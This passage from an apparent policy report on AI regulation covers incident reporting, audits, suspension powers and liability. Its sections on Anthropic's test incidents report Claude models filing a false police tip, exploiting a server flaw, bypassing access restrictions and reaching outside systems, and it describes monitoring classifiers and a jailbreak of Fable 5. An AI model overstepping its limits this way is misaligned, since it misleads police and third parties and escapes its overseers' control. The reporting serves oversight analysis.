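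The extra four days make little difference to an engineer looking for patterns over a year. The exclusions matter more, because minor crashes are far more common than deaths and can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The exclusions also make trends hard to interpret, since companies might have reported fewer crashes after June 2025 even if their cars crashed just as often.

Under all four sets of rules, the reporting deadline runs from when the company itself learns of the incident. A company that discovers a July incident in October and reports it within a week has met a 15-day deadline.

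### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, included a police form for tips. The model wrote on the form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had passed it on to investigators.

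That is a gap of 81 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". The police had the tip from the first day but had no way to know that software had written it. Anthropic had the records of the test, but the test's instructions were a poor guide to what to look for. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A monitor that only compared each action with the instructions might not have flagged the tip.

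The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and says it has notified every government agency involved. The company is the only source for most of these events, so outsiders cannot easily check its assessment of the impact.

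An earlier set of incidents shows how hard it can be to find such cases. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some other transcripts involving internet access, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Staff also found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

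The fourth incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. The company's own search missed it, and it came to light during preparation for an outside review. Nian and colleagues' measure of this kind of delay is "audit detection latency", the time from a violation to its discovery. A reporting deadline does not shorten this delay.

Monitoring that is fast enough can stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly reach the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably would not have stopped the false tip, because that test was supposed to use live web pages and the model only filled in a form. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed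 Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report the tip, because nobody was hurt. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the White House's AI task force responded to these incidents by demanding that companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called this "not optional". Even under such a duty, a company cannot report the behaviour until somebody notices it.

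### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of a commercial AI system. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination law, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

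*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Most importantly, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it did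 not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one.

The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The reports also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

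The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the department had found one.

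The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November to expect tougher enforcement from the department in general, because it has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. Penalties against employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt would be better evidence of change in hiring.

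Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but not the bias audits that the city requires (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). However, courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination suits, which gives employers a reason to test voluntarily.

### The chance of detection and the size of the penalty

Fines deter in much the same way as damages do in Shavell's model. A company compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected penalty:

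expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty

New York City's law sets a maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but the expected fine can be small if few violations are found. Suppose the law covers 3,200 employers, the department reviews 32 of them, and its reviewers notice one problem in 17. An employer in breach then has a 1% chance of being reviewed and, if reviewed, about a 6% chance of being caught. Its expected fine is about $320, far less than an audit is likely to cost.

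If the reviewers noticed every problem, the expected fine would rise to $5,475. If they also reviewed ten times as many employers, it would rise to $54,750. Raising the maximum fine tenfold instead would have the same effect in the formula, but more reviews have an advantage in practice, because some firms could not pay a much larger fine and courts may hesitate to impose a ruinous one for a missing web page.

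Publishing an audit can also cost an employer money. Suppose an impact ratio of 0.7, once public, makes an employer two percentage points more likely to lose a $5 million discrimination case. Publication then costs it $100,000 on average. Even if the employer would face the maximum fine when caught, it would save money on average by hiding the result unless the chance of detection was above 18%. *Null Compliance* suggests that some lawyers may advise their clients to hide such results.

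Incident reports create a similar problem, since a firm that reports an accident gives the regulator evidence against itself. If a firm has a 5% chance of being caught hiding an incident and the fine is $1 million, it will report only if reporting costs it less than $50,000. Regulators can make reporting more likely by treating prompt reports leniently and punishing concealment severely. The robotaxi company Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first reports of a crash in San Francisco left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had lost its permits by then, so the omission probably cost it more than the fine did.

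If firms were always forgiven for incidents they reported, they would have less reason to prevent them.

### Finding what firms do not report

A regulator can estimate how many incidents a company has failed to report by comparing its reports with a separate source, such as police records or insurance claims. Suppose a company reports 80 crashes, the police record 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The company's list contains 80% of the crashes the police know about. If it is equally complete for the rest, there were about 100 crashes, and the company failed to report 20. The true number is probably higher, because serious crashes are more likely to appear on both lists.

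Late reports can be honest mistakes. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after many of its crash reports arrived several months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A regulator can reasonably require companies to detect serious incidents within a set time, as well as to report them once they know. Otherwise, a company that monitors poorly has an easier legal duty than one that monitors well.

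Auditors can be swayed by self-interest too. New York City bars them from having a financial stake in the employer they audit, but the employer still chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how to change this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the regulator assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI audit involves more judgement than a smoke measurement, so repeat checks might be harder to interpret, but the Comptroller's second look at 32 companies suggests that they would find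 many problems.

Even independent auditors usually lack access to a hiring tool's software and training data, because most employers lease their tools from vendors and don't have that access themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could reach different results on the same tool while both following the rules. A law could place duties on the vendor as well as the employer, and give auditors a right to the data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give their auditors access to the relevant data, and bars them from paying auditors a fee that depends on the result.

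A count of incidents means little without a measure of use. In NHTSA's first ten months of data on driver-assistance systems, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. But Tesla also had far more cars with such systems on the road than most of its rivals, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while other makers often relied on customers to tell them. NHTSA therefore could not tell from the count alone whether Tesla's system was more dangerous. If every company had to report the miles driven with the system on, NHTSA could compare crash rates, though it would still have to allow for the type of road.

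The denominator of an incident rate has to fit the risk being measured. Anthropic's four break-ins amount to one per roughly 120 million transcripts in its widest search. The three it found first amount to one per 47,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The second figure is much more informative about that kind of test, because a model without internet access cannot break into anything.

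The share of New York City employers that comply with the audit law for hiring tools can't be calculated, because there is no full count of the tools in use. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. To measure compliance, the city would need a register of every hiring tool in use, including those that employers consider exempt, with a short statement of how much weight each employer gives the tool's output.

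## Powers to suspend or recall a system

The bank suspended its agent's power to pay new payees too late to protect the joinery firm, but in time to protect the next customer. Suspension is therefore both a prior and a later control, because it comes after the first sign of danger but before the system's next actions.

There are five main ways to stop an AI system.

| Kind of stop | Who decides | On what proof | How fast | How to reverse it |
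|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | The firm, when it sets the limit | A measurement passes the limit | Often under a second | Staff restart the system |
| Operator's shutdown | The firm that runs the system | Whatever the firm considers enough | Minutes, if someone on duty has the authority | The firm restarts the system |
| Temporary suspension | A regulator | Evidence of a serious current risk | Often the day of the decision | A hearing, or proof that the company has fixed the fault |
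| Withdrawal of permission | A regulator | Usually a firmer finding, after the company has replied | Weeks or months | An appeal or a new application |
| Product recall | Usually the manufacturer, sometimes a regulator | A defect, or a risk to health or safety | Days to announce, often months to finish | The manufacturer repairs the product, or contests the order |

Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations was a shutdown by the operator. A "recall" may be less drastic than it sounds, because makers of cars and medical devices also use the word for a software update that leaves the product with its owner.

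### Legal tests in the EU and at the FDA

The EU's AI Act gives companies the first duty to act. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct it, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The company normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the order, so an ordinary case can take five weeks after the evaluation ends. In an urgent case, the authority can skip the comment period and set a shorter deadline. If the company does not comply,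 the authority can ban the system from its national market. Other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no timetable for this procedure, and the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The procedure therefore suits a dispute about paperwork better than an emergency, such as someone using a model to attack a hospital.

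Companies start nearly all medical device recalls in the United States themselves, but the FDA can order one in two steps. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can have a hearing within ten days, after which the FDA can add a recall to the order. The FDA can also suspend a device's approval, but among AI devices this applies only to the few that went through premarket approval.

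### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and had never retested Power Peg.

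At 8:01 on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

At 9:30 customers' orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out new orders. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but their screen did not show it, and Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could block orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed the limit in under a second.

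The technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, after about 45 minutes, it had made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders and held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion.

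The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the router, no firm-wide limit that could block them and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies in another part of the business. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

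Somebody at Knight saw the problem almost immediately, so better monitoring after the market opened would have saved little. The firm lacked a rule requiring staff to disconnect the router before looking for the cause.

### Twenty-two days at Cruise

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

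Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the order, the video that officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect.

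The DMV's two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed the second. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff at the meeting had tried to play the full video but had a poor internet connection, and that they had not told the DMV about the dragging. The first ground did not depend on this dispute.

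Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV would have had to hold it within 21 days of the request, but the suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that a suspension has no set length and that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. KQED reported that the state's other robotaxi regulator, which had authorised Cruise's service in the city only that August, suspended the company's permit to carry passengers.

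Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It never restarted its robotaxi service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding that business in December 2024. The temporary suspension in effect became permanent, although the company's own decisions and the loss of trust in it contributed.

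The DMV received the full video halfway through the 22 days and acted at the end of them. Cruise's other driverless cars stayed on the road throughout. A regulator that depends on the company for evidence can be slow even when it has the power to act the same day. This is a good reason to treat concealment itself as a ground for suspension.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One suspension of an AI system in 2026 lasted nearly three weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

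At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models without a licence. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, likened the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government gave it only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's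 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has probably not received the technology behind it. In the letter, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later confirmed to Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and said that none had to.

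On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Cruise could at least read the grounds for its suspension and ask for a hearing within a fixed time, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate. The export control statute exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions.

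### How much harm happens before the stop

The harm a system does before someone stops it depends on how quickly it does harm and on three delays:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop)

Knight lost about $10 million per minute of trading on average. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic block after one minute would have saved about $450 million. The table applies the formula to four invented systems.

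| System and fault | Rate of harm | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Harm before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent that pays some invoices twice | £2,000 a day | 5 days | 1 day | 1 day | £14,000 |
| Trading program that repeats orders | £5 million a minute | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 minute | £60 million |
| Hiring tool that wrongly rejects people | 100 people a day | 300 days | 60 days | 5 days | 36,500 people |
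| Scan reader that misses cancers | 1 a week | 78 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 84 missed cancers |

Suspension can replace prior approval for the payment agent. If one such agent in ten has the fault, an examination that always found it would save an average of £1,400 per agent, and the bank can probably recover some of the duplicate payments anyway. A £20,000 examination would therefore cost much more than it saved.

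For the trading program, most of the delay comes from deciding to stop it. An automatic stop would cut the loss to about £5 million, so the stop itself may be the most useful thing to approve in advance. With the scan reader, a missed cancer may take more than a year to show, so even a regulator that decided and acted instantly would be too late for 78 patients. Emergency powers, however broad, are therefore a poor substitute for testing when harm is slow to appear.

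The formula also assumes that harm accumulates. If an agent can send a company's entire savings abroad in one payment, stopping the agent afterwards does not prevent the loss.

### Stopping a system that was safe

Suppose a system brings benefits of £100,000 a day but, if a reported fault is real, does £2 million of harm a day. Suspending it for the ten days a regulator needs to investigate would cost £1 million in lost benefits. Leaving it on would cause £20 million of harm if the fault is real, so suspension is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 5%.

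A regulator can reasonably suspend a system on evidence too weak to justify withdrawing its permission. If there is a 10% chance that the fault is real, nine out of ten such suspensions would stop a safe system, but each would last only ten days. A permanent ban on the same evidence would end the benefits of safe systems that a short investigation could have cleared.

The argument depends on the suspension being short. A regulator with no deadline may leave a safe system switched off because it risks blame for restarting it. The order could lapse after a fixed period unless the regulator renewed it with reasons. The calculation should also count only the harm that the suspension would prevent, which is why Anthropic's evidence about other models matters.

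### Systems that are dangerous to stop

Some systems do harm when they stop. A driverless car that halts where it is can block a fire engine, and during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Moving to a safer place to stop can also cause harm, as when Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency no-entry zones, which cars already inside must leave instead of stopping on the spot.

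A hospital that relies on software to sort urgent scans may no longer have enough staff to sort them by hand overnight. US law accounts for this by barring the FDA from ordering a recall of a device from hospitals if it finds that removing the device would be riskier than leaving it in use. A hospital can make a stop safer by regularly practising without the tool or by stopping its use for new patients first. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control that halts them in a safe state.

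Stopping a system's actions may not end the losses. When Knight Capital's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

### Copies beyond reach and services people rely on

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A government can order websites to remove the file and companies to stop using it, but people who want to use it for an attack are the least likely to obey. The decision to offer such a model for download is therefore the last effective opportunity to control it.

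Borders cause a milder version of the same problem. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order applied only in California, but Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that Waymo chose to leave freeways across the United States.

*California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on 5 November, and that a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, much sooner than in Cruise's case. It let Waymo continue on other streets, where the company provides more than half a million trips a week. A total ban would have stranded many more passengers, and a regulator that could impose only a total ban might well have waited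 until someone was hurt before acting.

Before release, the pressure on a regulator can be towards excessive caution. After release it can reverse, towards letting a popular system run, because people notice when they lose a service they use every day. A regulator can reduce that pressure by limiting a suspension to the roads, users or functions where the fault appears.

A partial suspension still needs a good test for when to lift it. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May, after similar incidents, and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The rides returned in late July, and just over three months later the cars were driving into work zones again. The DMV now wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Ordinary freeway miles would provide little such evidence. Even if the cars passed through 300 work zones without a mistake,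 the DMV could be 95% confident only that their error rate was below about 1%, so most of the evidence may have to come from test tracks, simulations and cars with a safety driver.

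## Redress and liability after harm

Suspending an AI system stops it from harming more people but does not help those it has already harmed. Suppose a council's software wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit, the tenant falls behind on the rent, and the landlord evicts them. Correction reverses the decision, so the council restarts the benefit and pays what it owes. Compensation is money for harm that correction does not undo, such as the cost of moving and temporary housing. A regulatory fine punishes the council, and the tenant usually gets none of it. Civil liability is a legal duty to the tenant that a court can enforce, normally by ordering compensation.

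Correction is usually the cheapest remedy, and it may be all the tenant needs if it comes quickly. A right to contest an automated decision, like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, is much more useful in the first week than after the eviction.

Some regulators can order compensation as well as impose fines. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has been able to do both without going to court since April 2025. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA ordered more than £2.3 million in redress and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines between April and mid-October 2026. These cases were not specifically about AI. Customers did not have to sue for this redress, which is a major advantage for people whose losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer, such as a refused refund of £4.

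### One burst pipe and three kinds of claim

Suppose an energy company offers its customers an AI agent, built by a software firm, that runs their heating. One customer goes away for a week in January, and the agent switches off the boiler to save money. The pipes freeze and burst, and the repairs cost £20,000.

| Claim | What the customer must prove | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed them a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable kind of damage | The company tested the agent properly and had no warning of the fault |
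| Strict liability | The agent's action caused the damage | The law does not apply strict liability to heating software |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the damage | The agent was as safe as people could expect, or the court decides that software is not a product |

In a negligence claim, the customer needs evidence beyond the flood itself that the company was careless, such as a frost test it skipped or earlier complaints it ignored. The European think tank interface points out that an AI agent's unpredictability makes it difficult to show that anyone could have prevented the harm. It suggests moving responsibility to developers as agents become more autonomous, much as Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves it away from the person in the driver's seat.

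Negligence claims over AI can succeed. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer to compare with the airline's real policy, which is clearer evidence than most people rejected by a scoring system have.

Under strict liability, the customer would only have to show that the agent's action caused the pipe to burst. But courts and legislatures have mostly reserved strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and for keeping wild animals.

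Under the UK's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a consumer does not have to prove fault but must prove that the product was defective, as Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains. An AI agent that controls a home's heating and lets the pipes freeze is probably defective. It would be harder to call an AI scan reader defective for missing one cancer in 50, because people don't expect it to be perfect.

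UK law also leaves some doubt about whether software by itself is a product. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) include this question, and the Commission is consulting on reform until 14 January 2027, according to its *Product liability* page. In the meantime, the customer could sue the energy company for breach of contract, which may be simpler. If the water brings down a neighbour's ceiling, the neighbour has no contract with either company and would need one of the three claims in the table.

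Other legal claims cover harm caused by words. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft statement of English law on AI that covers professional negligence, negligent misstatement and defamation. An adviser who relies on a false AI answer could face a professional negligence claim, and a company whose chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime could face a defamation claim.

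### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers stand-alone software, software that people use over the internet and AI systems, according to Pliauskaite (2024) in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a business. The directive applies only to products that companies first sell or bring into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

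The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) normally lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. If an update in November caused the heating agent to ignore frost, the software firm would be liable even if the version it sold in June was safe. An update that substantially changes an older product can also bring it under the directive.

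Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them, as Chambers' *Defective by design* notes, but the directive helps them in two ways. First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The customer with the burst pipe could ask for the agent's logs and the results of its frost tests, if the software firm still has them.

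The other form of help is a set of presumptions, which the manufacturer can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
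- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, causation or both. The claimant first has to show that what the court is to presume is likely.

The last presumption could matter most for AI, but it is narrower than it sounds. A patient who knows only that software missed their cancer has not shown that a defect is likely, because even a good system will miss some cancers. They would also need evidence of, for example, an unusually high rate of missed cancers at their hospital.

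The directive's main weakness is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work, and only individuals can claim. It does not cover purely financial loss, nor discrimination or a breach of privacy by itself. The homeowner with the burst pipe would therefore have a claim, but the joinery firm that lost £40,000 to a fraudster would not, nor would a job applicant whom software wrongly rejected.

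Most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list are decisions about things like work, credit, education and public benefits, and most of the harm they cause is of kinds the directive excludes. The directive will do much more for people injured by cars, medical devices and household machines.

### The AI Liability Directive that the EU withdrew

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these gaps. The European Commission put it forward in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. An AIhub essay treats the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from accountability.

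The proposal left national courts to decide what counted as fault and which losses a claimant could recover. It would have made a breach of duty, and the breach's effect on the system, easier to prove. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Once a claimant had proved a relevant breach, the court could have presumed that the breach influenced what the system did.

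Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because of a low credit score. Under the proposal, the applicant would have had to prove that the score's provider broke the AI Act's rules on training data, that this probably affected the score, and that the score led to the refusal. The court would then have presumed the link between the bad data and the low score, which is the hardest step for an outsider to prove. A national law that did not compensate for purely financial losses would still have been an obstacle.

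Its withdrawal is therefore a loss for claimants, but a smaller one than it may appear. In discrimination cases, EU equality law already moves the burden of proof to the defendant once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination.

### The UK regulators' position

The UK's regulators say that existing law applies to AI agents. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is.

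Comparing an AI agent to an employee works less well in a negligence claim. If a heating engineer carelessly floods a customer's home, the employer must pay even if it trained and supervised the engineer perfectly. But this rule applies only if the employee was at fault. AI agents have no legal personality, as Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* points out, so an agent cannot be negligent. The customer may have to prove that the company itself was careless, and could be worse off than if a person had made the same mistake. A statute could solve this by treating an agent's act as an employee's.

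On 30 October 2026 the four regulators in the DRCF published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for consumers instead of businesses. The statement describes how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents and how the regulators will work together (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). On 16 November the regulators followed it with a joint letter to ministers that set out what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

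Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) reported that Meta had told it about the launch several weeks before, and had made its terms and conditions fairer after discussions. Nobody needed to authorise the launch, so the prospect of later enforcement probably helped to change the terms before anyone used the product. The CMA did not list the changes, so it is hard to judge how much they help. It also said that terms should not surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

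### Lawsuits in progress

Three sets of American cases test liability for very different kinds of harm. Most of what the plaintiffs say in them is still allegation.

| Case | Main allegation | What a judge or jury has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings contributed to a death | A jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025; Tesla has appealed |
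| *Mobley v. Workday* | Hiring software discriminated by race, age and disability | A judge let the case proceed, and provisionally allowed a nationwide group claim on age in May 2025; neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates |
| State suits against OpenAI | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not | The complaints are recent, and their claims remain allegations |

The Tesla case began with a crash in Florida in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

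In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict against Tesla or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The reduction would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. The attorneys general argue that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation.

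The case is also a good argument for disclosure rules. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. Few injured people could afford such an expert, and even with one, the plaintiffs waited more than six years for a verdict.

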